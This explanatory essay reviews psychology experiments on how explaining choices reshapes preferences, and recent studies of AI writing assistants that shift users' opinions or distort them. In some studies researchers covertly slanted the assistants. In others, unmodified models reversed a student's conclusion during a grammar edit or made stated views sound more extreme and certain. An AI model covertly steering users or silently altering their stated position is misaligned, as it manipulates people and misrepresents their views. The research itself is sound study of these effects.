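Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' opinions of strawberry jams with those of experts. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students tasted five jams that trained tasters had found to vary in quality. Half then wrote why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote why they had chosen their university subject. When the students rated the jams, those who had given reasons for their opinions of the jams agreed less with the experts than the others did.

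In a second experiment, Wilson and Schooler had 243 students choose university courses. They asked some to analyse their reasons and others to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither. The "experts" were students who had already evaluated the courses.

But a student who disagrees with an expert about jam is not making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues therefore asked people later whether they were happy with their choice, in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993).

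The researchers showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, understanding that nobody would collect their answers. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then rated the posters and, while alone, chose one to take home.

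Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About three and a half weeks later, the researchers phoned the students and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up, and would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On average, those who had given reasons were less satisfied. Both groups had initially given high ratings to the posters they chose, so the difference was not due to initial dislike.

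Wilson and colleagues think that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, and that these may have little to do with why they like something. The students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, but about equal numbers for the paintings. They then rated the posters in line with the reasons they had written. Over the next few weeks, they probably forgot those reasons and went back to their usual way of looking at pictures.

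The experiment was too small to show reliably that the students who gave reasons and took a humorous poster were the ones who regretted their choice, since only six of those reached by phone had done both. The average difference between the two main groups is better evidence, because the researchers assigned students to them at random. The experiments with jams and courses support the general idea, but they measured agreement with experts instead of satisfaction, and Wilson and Schooler worked on them too.

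Wilson and colleagues expect giving reasons to do harm only when the reasons that come to mind conflict with what a person feels. Someone who likes a can opener, for example, can usually explain why. People who know a lot about a subject tend to give reasons that agree with each other. In the poster experiment, the effect of giving reasons seemed to be concentrated among students who had taken few art courses, though with so few students this difference was uncertain. Wilson and colleagues also cite evidence that people who focus on how they feel, without trying to explain it, do not disturb their preferences in this way. More practice at giving reasons may not help, because in another study people who analysed their reasons four times changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once.

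So writing could help the resident with one part of her decision and hurt with another. Whether clearing the strip would cause flooding is a factual question, and her feelings are a poor guide to it. Writing down her argument might help her notice a gap in it. But if she cares most about the feeling of walking under the oaks, she may leave that out of her comment and write about flooding instead, because flooding is easier to explain. An AI draft would not prevent this, because it too would probably be full of reasons that are easy to put into words, and they might not be reasons she had thought of.

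### Defending an answer one never gave

The posters show that people can change a preference by explaining it. Other experiments show that people can explain a preference they never had.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some praised details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected. Psychologists call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

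Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, considered whether faces might be a special case, since people may see a face as a whole and find it hard to say what has changed. They therefore had supermarket shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the chosen one for the other. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

People can also fail to notice changes to their stated opinions. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 people fill in a questionnaire about moral principles or current issues. A hidden flap then reversed the wording of two statements, so someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When the researchers asked participants to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements. Many argued coherently for the opposite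 of the view they had stated a few minutes earlier.

These participants might simply have been going along with the experimenter, so *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018) tested whether the false answers had a lasting effect. Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered some of people's answers about political issues in two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. In the first, participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they answered the same questions again later in the session and a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people whom the researchers had asked to give arguments for the altered answers.

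This is a problem for the idea that people can make an AI-written draft their own by working with it. Suppose the resident accepts a draft that opposes all clearance, then explains to a neighbour why the strip must stay. Explaining the view may strengthen her belief in it, whether or not she would have reached it alone. But the participants in these experiments thought they were reading their own answers, while the resident knows that an AI wrote the draft. She may therefore read it more critically, so experiments on AI suggestions are a better guide to how much such a draft would influence her.

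### Coming to believe what one writes for others

People often adjust what they write to suit the reader, and this can change their own views. In *"Saying Is Believing"* (1978), Tory Higgins and William Rholes had students read about a man whose behaviour could be seen as good or bad, for example as persistent or stubborn. The students then described him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him.

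Students wrote more favourable descriptions of a man when the reader liked him. They later remembered the original information about him as closer to what they had written, and their own liking for him shifted in the same direction. Students who expected to write a description but never did showed no such change. Writing the description therefore seems to have mattered, not just knowing what the reader thought.

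Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues replicated the effect on memory in *How Communication Goals Determine When Audience Tuning Biases Memory* (2008). Across four experiments, the effect was stronger when people adjusted their message to reach a shared understanding with the reader than when they adjusted it for other reasons, such as earning a reward or being polite. All of this research is about how people describe someone else, so it is only indirect evidence about preferences.

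Still, it suggests that delegating the writing could sometimes protect a preference. If the resident softens her comment for a council that wants more housing, she may come to like the plan more than she did before. This is another reason for her to write a private note first and leave the public version to an AI. Delegating would protect her preference less if she were writing to the council purely as a tactic, since her own words would then affect her less anyway.

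### Judging a preference that someone else helped to form

If people often construct their preferences as they answer, some influence is unavoidable, so it is not enough to object that an AI influenced the result. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about doctors who explain treatments so that patients can decide for themselves. If patients construct their preferences during that conversation, a doctor who describes the options is helping to construct them. MacLean thinks doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, which takes a longer and more interactive conversation than usual. The same could be asked of an AI that helps someone write, and an AI that returns a finished draft in reply to a one-line request does badly by that standard.

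Slovic also describes a proposal he made with Gregory and Lichtenstein for surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect the environment. They recommend that survey designers help people build a value they can defend, instead of trying to uncover one that already exists. Designers would do this by taking people through the separate things they care about and how much each matters. The resident could work through these in writing, but she could also do it by answering questions.

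It is harder to say what makes one constructed preference better than another. Kahneman suggested asking people which of their own answers they endorse. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman argues that most people feel their "true self" is better expressed when they are calm, have time to reflect and see a question in broad terms. He accepts that asking them doesn't always work. People often give conflicting answers about saving lives depending only on whether the question is worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost. When they learn this, they are often "dumbfounded" and can't say which answer is theirs. Sugden doubts that people have such a true self, or that they would consistently identify it with their calm self.

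Kahneman's test gives some support to slow, careful writing, since it allows time for reflection. But the students in the poster experiment also reflected, and were less satisfied afterwards. So the resident can't assume that a comment she wrote herself expresses a better preference than one she read and approved. If she approves a draft, though, she may begin to hold the preference in it once she has defended it. She could guard against both risks by choosing between the strip and nothing before she reads or writes any arguments, and returning to the question a few days later. If her answer has changed, she can ask whether she learned something about the forest or just found a reason that was easy to put into words.

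## Experiments in which AI suggestions change writers' opinions

People who write with an AI, unlike the participants in the choice-blindness experiments, know that the suggestions are not their own, so they might resist them. Several experiments have tested this by randomly assigning some writers an assistant that favours one side of a question. The researchers then look for an attitude shift, which is a difference between the opinion writers report afterwards and either their own earlier answers or those of a control group.

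### An assistant that favours one side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. It ran on GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI. For half of these writers, hidden instructions told the model to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other half, why it is bad.

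Writers who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The two assistants also shifted writers' own opinions, by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which psychologists usually count as small effects. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

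The experiment covered only one topic, which the researchers chose partly because few people hold entrenched views on it. They waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. The assistants seem to have influenced those answers too.

### Two larger experiments

Most of the same team dealt with these problems in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments and includes an interview with Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead researcher.

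In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. A control group wrote without help. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had programmed to favour standardised testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without an assistant. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to disguise the purpose of the study.

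On a five-point scale, people who had written with the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. The average difference is the same as if almost half of them had moved one step toward that position. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions some weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. People who used it moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while the control group did not. This is better evidence than the 2023 survey because it compares people with their own earlier answers and because many people already have firm views on the death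 penalty.

Most participants who saw the slanted suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. Jakesch and colleagues had found that people were less likely to notice the slant when it matched their own views. In their study, 10% of writers who agreed with the assistant's suggestions found them unbalanced, compared with 30% of writers who disagreed.

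In the second of the newer experiments, the researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, since similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that disclaimers did not make writers edit an AI's text more often.

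This may be because a warning concerns the whole set of suggestions, while a writer judges them one at a time. Suppose the resident knows that her assistant is biased towards housing. It suggests "young families cannot afford to live here", and she keeps the sentence after checking that it is true. Her check doesn't reveal the bias, because the bias lies in what the assistant leaves out, such as a sentence about the oaks.

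### How a suggestion enters the writer's thinking

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with the same kind of slanted assistant. The interviewer replayed each session on screen, paused when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the person had been thinking. The researchers used the answers to describe what they call reactive writing, in which people respond to suggestions instead of starting from their own ideas.

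The influence begins when a suggestion interrupts the writer's thinking. The assistant offered text after a pause of about two seconds, but people often pause to think. One participant, a trained writer, described stopping to compose the next thought when a sentence appeared: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This participant began typing fast enough to prevent suggestions from appearing.

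The writer then goes from working out what she thinks about the topic to deciding whether she agrees with a suggested sentence. That takes less effort, and many participants were easily satisfied. Some kept a suggestion because it didn't contradict anything they meant to say, or because they admired the prose and took it as a sign of expertise. Two came to trust the assistant so much that they accepted suggestions without reading them to the end. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted sentences about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

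Finally, writers build on the suggestions they accept. Participants shortened sentences, swapped in words they used more often and added examples from their own lives. One accepted a general statement that social media connects people, felt a need to explain why they had said it, and went on to write about personal experience. The same participant deleted "overall" from the sentence "overall, social media is good for society", which weakened the claim but kept the assistant's framing. Two others disagreed with the suggestions they saw and wrote replies to them, so even rejected suggestions could determine what people wrote about.

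This might take the resident less than a minute. She types "The forest matters to this town because" and stops, half thinking of a walk under the oaks. The assistant suggests "it is one of the few sites where affordable homes could go". She thinks of her daughter, agrees, and adds a sentence about rents. Everything she has written is true and she believes it, but she may not think again of the walk, which she would have had to weigh against the homes.

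If Galbraith's account of writing is right, this interruption would be especially harmful, because the suggestion could replace the sentence in which a doubt would have emerged. Nobody has tested this, and the interviews can't show which ideas people lost.

Participants nevertheless felt in control, mainly because they could always reject or change a suggestion. One participant saw in the replay that the essay had moved away from a neutral starting point, but was comfortable with this because it would have been easy to undo. Three of the 19 found the assistant intrusive throughout, usually because its opinions or style didn't match theirs.

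The interviews are good evidence of how reactive writing feels but weaker evidence of what caused each choice. The choice-blindness experiments found that people can fluently explain choices they never made, and a replay only partly protects against that. The researchers therefore also looked at what people did.

### Suggested topics in people's own sentences

Bhat and colleagues analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment on social media, so their study is a closer look at the same people, not a second sample.

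People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it, but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone. In the logged sessions, which averaged about 250 seconds, suggestions were on screen for 109 to 112 seconds. The researchers calculated that the control group's ordinary pauses would have kept suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds if that group had had the same assistant. People with the assistant probably spent the extra 37 seconds or more reading and judging suggestions, which may explain why they saved so little time.

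The researchers then used an LLM to sort the essays and suggestions into 20 topics, such as loneliness or global connections. If a person saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high. In the text people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Each suggestion on a topic was also associated with about two more self-typed words on it.

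Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 in 100 writers would have mentioned loneliness in their own words anyway, multiplying the odds by 1.65 raises that to about 29 in 100. The effect is noticeable, but most writers in this example would still not mention loneliness.

The figure of 1.65 doesn't rule out that these writers had accepted suggestions on the topic. Someone could accept a sentence about loneliness and then type a second one herself. What people wrote may also have influenced the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever was already on the page. A person who had begun to write about loneliness was probably more likely to see suggestions about it.

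Comparing the groups avoids that second problem, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. The suggestions must have caused those differences, although the text compared includes suggestions people accepted as well as words they typed themselves.

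### Why opinions moved

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions told people something new, such as an argument about teenagers' mental health. New information could explain much of the shift in opinion but probably not all of it, because reading a list of the arguments changed opinions less than writing with the assistant did. This comparison may understate the effect of information. People saw the list before they started writing, so they may have skimmed or forgotten it, whereas the assistant showed them each argument just as they were looking for something to say.

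Jakesch and colleagues report that the essays leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, which is another reason to doubt that arguments gradually persuaded people. But this finding is about what people wrote, and their private opinions might have changed later or more slowly.

Suggestions may also change opinions by taking up attention. If people read suggestions during pauses when they would otherwise have searched their memories, they end up with fewer considerations of their own and more of the assistant's. The interviews and the time on screen are both consistent with this explanation. Williams-Ceci mentions a related possibility to Dolan, that the assistant's viewpoint becomes easier to bring to mind. However, the researchers did not measure what participants would have remembered without interruption.

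A third explanation is self-persuasion. People tend to find an argument more convincing if they have produced or developed it themselves. Bhat and colleagues think this happens when writers add their own experience to an accepted suggestion. Williams-Ceci suggests that people might adjust their opinion to match what they have written, to avoid the discomfort of contradicting themselves, or might infer their opinion from the text, as they would infer another writer's. The "saying is believing" experiments found a similar effect without AI.

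An early suggestion may also have worked as an anchor, fixing how people saw the question and keeping their later thoughts close to it. Bhat and colleagues compare this to how news coverage influences which issues people think about, even when reporters don't tell them what to conclude.

The experiments can't show whether attention, self-persuasion or anchoring changed people's opinions. According to Dolan, opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people in the first 2026 experiment who accepted none of the AI's text. Copying the AI's words was probably not necessary for the shift, although people who chose not to accept any text might have differed from the rest in other ways. The result is compatible with all three explanations, including self-persuasion, because someone can reject a suggested sentence and then make the same point in her own words. Williams-Ceci says the team did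 not design the experiments to identify the mechanism.

Researchers could test how suggestions change opinions by asking half of the writers to list their own considerations before the assistant switches on. If suggestions work mainly by displacing what writers would have remembered, the list should reduce the change. If writers persuade themselves by elaborating on the suggestions they accept, the list should help much less. Bhat and colleagues similarly recommend that designers hold back suggestions at the cursor until the writer's direction is clear, and put any that might change it in a sidebar.

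The implications for delegating writing depend on which explanation is right. If slanted suggestions lead writers to persuade themselves, they are a new form of propaganda, and an assistant without a slant would avoid the problem. But if the suggestions displace writers' attention, any assistant that interrupts would be a problem, however balanced, because the resident would still be judging sentences when she could have been finding out what she cares about.

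### Assistants that nobody has slanted

In all of these experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to know how far such an assistant could shift people's opinions, and they accept that most real assistants will have weaker and less consistent biases. Bhat and colleagues call their assistant an "analytic extreme" that makes the process easier to see. They argue that even a supposedly neutral model offers some examples and arguments rather than others, but concede that the persuasive effects may depend on using an opinionated model.

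The researchers have two further replies. The first is that somebody may well build a bias into an assistant. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three studies, calls this "a very plausible scenario" in a statement quoted by Scientific American. The second is that participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, while people use real ones for years, and Jakesch and colleagues point out that millions of people may use the same model. A small influence in one direction could then matter more than a large one in an experiment. The warning is reasonable, but it assumes that small shifts add up, and people who use an assistant every day might equally learn to discount its suggestions.

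Studies of unmodified models offer some support for the first part of the argument, that slant needn't be deliberate. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gives examples of a model advising two people who lean in opposite directions on the same question. Both replies are framed as even-handed, but both favour the side that the model picks when forced to choose. These studies measure only what models write, so they don't show whether readers' opinions change.

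*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLMs influenced users' views. For each political topic, the researchers picked the models whose usual answers leaned furthest to the left and to the right. But the users were consulting an AI about politics, which is closer to asking for an opinion than to getting help with writing.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary writing. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an unmodified model however they liked. People who had the model generate much of their text were nearly 70% more likely to produce an essay that took neither side.

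The 70% figure describes the essays, not what the writers thought later. The researchers also let people decide how much to rely on the model, and someone with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write the essay. If writers' opinions did follow their essays, an ordinary assistant might leave people undecided where a biased one would persuade them. That would threaten people's ability to form preferences more directly than anything in the experiments with biased assistants.

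### How long the shift lasts

None of the three studies with slanted assistants measured opinions weeks after the writing. The second 2026 experiment first measured them weeks before the task, but its last measurement came soon after it. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was "likely transient" and compared it to the effect of ordinary advertising.

Some evidence on how long opinion changes last comes from conversations in which an AI openly tries to persuade people. In a master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) studied 632 people's attitudes to legalising kidney sales. Most of them exchanged a few messages with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued in favour, while a control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. Depending on the group, the chatbot appealed to overall benefits, moral duty or emotion, or used a story.

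All four kinds of argument changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained after a week. After seven weeks only the story still had an effect, though Sheen found some change across the groups as a whole after 18 weeks. That last result is less certain because only 350 people were still answering by then.

Sheen expected the changes to last because a conversation makes people respond to arguments and put their own thoughts into words. Reactive writing also makes people elaborate on what they read, so its effects might last too. But a chatbot that argues about kidneys for several minutes is a much more concentrated influence than a few suggested half-sentences. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested students a week after some of them had written with ordinary ChatGPT, but they measured knowledge and essay quality,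 not opinions.

### Changed opinions and lost abilities

*Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) came closer to measuring a preference than research on whether people think social media is good for society, because that opinion doesn't involve ranking options. In the experiment, 672 people read the CVs of two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John, and wrote evaluations with an autocomplete tool. The tool's suggestions about Jennifer used traits that people stereotypically associate with men, such as "analytical", traits that they associate with women, such as "supportive", or neutral traits. Its suggestions about John were always neutral.

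People who saw the stereotypically male traits rated Jennifer as more competent, were more likely to choose her as leader and offered her a higher salary. They were also less willing to work with her. So steered suggestions can affect a choice between two people, and researchers outside Naaman's group have found such an effect too. They hoped to use it to reduce bias against women. Suggestions may even bring someone's ranking of applicants closer to their own values, if they believe in judging applicants fairly but a stereotype had biased them.

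Participants in these experiments wrote one short text and then reported what they thought about its topic. The experiments didn't test whether people had more trouble reaching a settled ranking on a new question, so the shifts in opinions and rankings aren't evidence that people lost the ability to form preferences.

Writers' failure to notice the influence is more worrying, because people who don't know their opinion has changed have no reason to reconsider it. That failure may not be unique to AI either, since people are often poor judges of what has influenced them.

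The interviews and logs add a plausible account of how delegating even a few words could take the place of forming a preference while the assistant is running. Bhat and colleagues describe their study as "not strictly causal", and their participants spent about four minutes on a question someone else had set. The resident may have thought about the forest for months before she opens her laptop, which should make it easier for her to spot a suggestion she disagrees with.

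## Experiments comparing what writers mean with what AI-assisted text says

Even if an AI doesn't change someone's opinion, the text it writes for them may misstate that opinion. Researchers who study this look for distortion, a systematic difference between what a writer's own text and the AI-assisted text convey. The most direct way to measure distortion is to compare two versions of the same text, one by the writer alone and one with an AI's help.

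### The same opinion written twice

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), whose disclaimers failed to make writers edit more, were mainly interested in distortion. For *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, they asked 1,501 UK adults for their opinions on three political propositions each, from a pool of 100 that included making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. Someone who agrees with that proposition wants the government to act in a particular way, so these opinions are closer to preferences than a view on whether social media is good for society is.

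For each proposition, writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers then gave the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote another paragraph. They chose the input and the model at random. Writers edited the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, then said which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

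Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and usually changed very little when they did. They preferred it to their own in 63.0% of cases, preferred their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so they can't have chosen the AI's just to save effort.

Next, 10,017 other people read the paragraphs without being told that an AI might have written some of them. Each reader judged about ten paragraphs on 29 dimensions, including how extreme the writer's opinion seemed, how clear the text was and how educated the writer sounded. The main comparison used the AI's paragraphs as edited by the writers. It left out cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, since they would probably not have sent the AI's version.

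### What readers thought of the writers

When writers had the AI's help, readers rated them 4.3 points more extreme and 7.4 points more confident on a 100-point scale. They rated the paragraphs 22.7 points more informative and 9.0 points clearer. Readers also thought the writers were more optimistic and less angry, and the odds that they placed a writer in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high.

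A difference of 4.3 points would be hard to notice in a single comment on the forest plan. But all three models distorted writers' opinions in much the same way, and on most dimensions the AI-assisted paragraphs seemed more alike than the writers' own. A council that received hundreds of such comments might conclude that residents were more confident and more alike than they were.

The amount of distortion depended on what the AI had to work with. Averaged over the 20 dimensions that readers scored from 0 to 100, the two versions differed by:

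- 10.2 points when the AI saw only the rating
- 9.8 points when it saw the bullet points
- 5.9 points when it had the full paragraph and an instruction to "improve" it
- 4.5 points when it had the full paragraph and an instruction to "rewrite" it

The researchers assigned the inputs at random, so the inputs must have caused these differences. Bullet points helped surprisingly little, perhaps because notes like the resident's don't show how much each point matters or how firmly she holds it. A full paragraph shows more of this, but the AI's version still differed from the writer's.

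Some of this distortion may benefit the writer. In a follow-up study, 802 readers could give part of a 20p sum to a paragraph's writer, and they gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In another, AI-assisted paragraphs moved 7,996 readers' opinions 1.41 points further than the writers' own paragraphs did. This persuasive advantage came from the paragraphs the AI had distorted most, and those it had distorted least had no reliable advantage. The measure of distortion also counted improvements such as greater clarity, so the result doesn't show that misstating an opinion makes it persuasive. Still, if the resident mainly wants to win over the council, she has a reason to send a comment that doesn't quite say what she thinks.

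### Attempts to reduce the distortion

Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers which changes they would accept from an AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated seeming clearer at 80.8 on average, but seeming more extreme at only 35.0. Yet they approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme. They may not have known about this effect, or may have put up with it because they liked the rest of the paragraph.

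To find out, the researchers showed some of a new group of 669 writers a disclaimer before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. It warned about changes that people tend to dislike, changes that people tend to like, or both. The disclaimers did not make writers edit more, and they did not reliably change how often writers preferred the AI's paragraph. Röttger and colleagues think this makes ignorance an unlikely explanation. But, as with slanted suggestions, a general warning may not help a writer spot the problem in a particular text.

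The researchers then tried changing the AI's output in an experiment with 769 writers, in which the AI always worked from bullet points. They first added a 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's position. This reduced the added extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Prompts had a clearer but still limited effect on style in *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), in which three newer models rewrote 300 personal stories. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes in style 32% smaller, but the stories still changed in the same direction.

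The other method, reranking, worked better. Röttger and colleagues used the readers' ratings from the main study to train two AI models. One predicted from a writer's bullet points how extreme readers would find the writer's own paragraph. The other predicted how extreme they would find each of several AI drafts. The system then picked the draft whose predicted rating best matched the one for the writer's own paragraph, penalizing drafts that were too extreme more than drafts that were too moderate.

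Reranking cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI's paragraph in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Reranking also removed about 27% of the confidence and clarity that the AI usually added. Readers tend to see confident, clear writers as more extreme, so it is hard to reduce one impression without reducing the others. Röttger and colleagues point out that AI companies will have little incentive to train less distorting assistants if users like them less.

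### Essays that took no side

In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use an AI, GPT-4o mini. The researchers counted 28 of the 55 as light users because they reported that the AI had generated less than 40% of their text and their chat logs matched this. These 28 included 12 people who refused to let the AI generate their essay. The other 27 were heavy users.

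Another model, GPT-4o, classified which side each essay took. The nearly 70% increase in neutral essays among heavy users is relative. For example, if 30 in 100 people writing alone had written neutral essays, about 51 in 100 heavy users would have done so.

This comparison is not randomised, because people chose how heavily to use the AI. The random assignment would support comparing all 55 people who had AI with the 45 who did not, but not comparing only the 27 who relied on it most.

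Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-generated essays did not convey what people thought. But their questionnaire before the task asked about AI and writing habits, not about money and happiness, so the essays can't be compared with participants' earlier views. If a heavy AI user was undecided, a neutral essay described her view correctly.

Compared with people who wrote alone, heavy users did find their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result.

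### Revising a finished draft

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection in a second study, which used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models to compare how a person and an AI revised the same text.

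They represented each essay as a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, and measured how far each revision moved it. The students' revisions were small and went in various directions, while the models' were larger and mostly went in the same direction, towards a more formal and impersonal style and often towards support for self-driving cars.

In one example, a student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Asked to revise the essay for grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which turned the student's reason for doubting the technology into a reason to adopt it. The model also removed "perhaps" and added that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which turned a tentative doubt into a condition for going ahead. The new sentence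 doesn't make sense, because it gives the advantages of self-driving cars as the reason America is not ready for them.

Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed conclusions in this way, but they give examples without counting how often it happened. Some of the instructions were also less strict than their names suggest. The instruction for "minimal" edits told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. In one set of measurements, grammar edits changed the essays about three times as much when the model had the expert's comments as when it had only the draft and the request to fix its grammar. Many of those comments were about content, and the model may have been acting on them.

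Van Nuenen found that rewriting preserved the overall meaning of personal stories fairly well. The rewritten stories scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.22 for unrelated texts. But a score for a whole text can stay high when a few words change its conclusion. If the AI changes the resident's comment from saying she would accept clearing the strip to saying she "would not accept" it, nearly everything else in the comment stays the same.

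### More extreme or more neutral

Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem more extreme, while Abdulhai and colleagues found more essays that took no side. Both results can be right, because the AI had different information in each study. In the first, it always had the writer's position, if only as a number. A model given a number showing that someone strongly agrees with compulsory vaccination can write a paragraph in favour of it, but may leave out doubts that the number doesn't convey.

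The people who wrote about money and happiness could ask the AI anything, including the essay question. When one light user asked how money leads to happiness, the model's answer began by describing the relationship as "complex and multifaceted". Someone who copied that answer would likely have ended up with a neutral essay. Similarly, if the resident asks for a comment on the forest plan without saying which side she is on, she may get a balanced one.

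The studies also measured different things. Röttger and colleagues averaged readers' scores for two paragraphs by the same person, and an average can rise even if some paragraphs become more neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues compared different people and counted how many of their essays took a side. Researchers could test how much the input matters by giving one model the same questions with and without the writer's position, then having the same readers judge all the texts.

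A text can also become more extreme in one respect and milder in another. Readers in the first study thought the AI-assisted writers held stronger opinions but were less angry. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, found a similar softening of tone when four small models polished online comments and other messages. After one model's polishing, software trained to detect hostility could recover only 42% as much information about how hostile the originals were as it could before, though it could still identify their topics and whether they were positive or negative. Retraining the software on polished messages restored only 39% of what it had lost, because messages that had differed in hostility now read almost the same. A model that changed fewer words caused a much smaller loss.

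The extra confidence may come partly from lost qualifications, like the student's "perhaps". For example, "I could probably live with losing the strip" becomes a firmer offer without "probably". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and medical reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a claim sound more certain as less certain. This could help explain how readers saw the political paragraphs, though nobody has shown that it does.

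### Whether approval shows that a text is accurate

Röttger and colleagues measure how far the AI's text departs from the writer's own, but the writer's own text may not be the right standard. People often write badly, especially in a paid online study. A resident who strongly opposes a plan might write a comment that sounds half-hearted. If an AI's version makes her seem more extreme, it may be closer to her actual view.

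Writers' own explanations support this reading. Of those who preferred the AI's paragraph, 52.1% (about a third of all cases in the study) said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written. They had just worked through the question and could compare the two texts, so there is no reason to dismiss their explanations.

On the other hand, people's explanations of their choices are not very reliable, as the choice-blindness experiments showed with faces, jams and political opinions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found the same with AI-written text. In that experiment, 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and, in some rounds, were then shown the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. Those texts were not about the participants' own views, which people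 should be better at recognizing. But the writers in the UK study picked their reasons from a list, and "it reflects my opinion better" is an easy reason to give for preferring a paragraph that is only better written.

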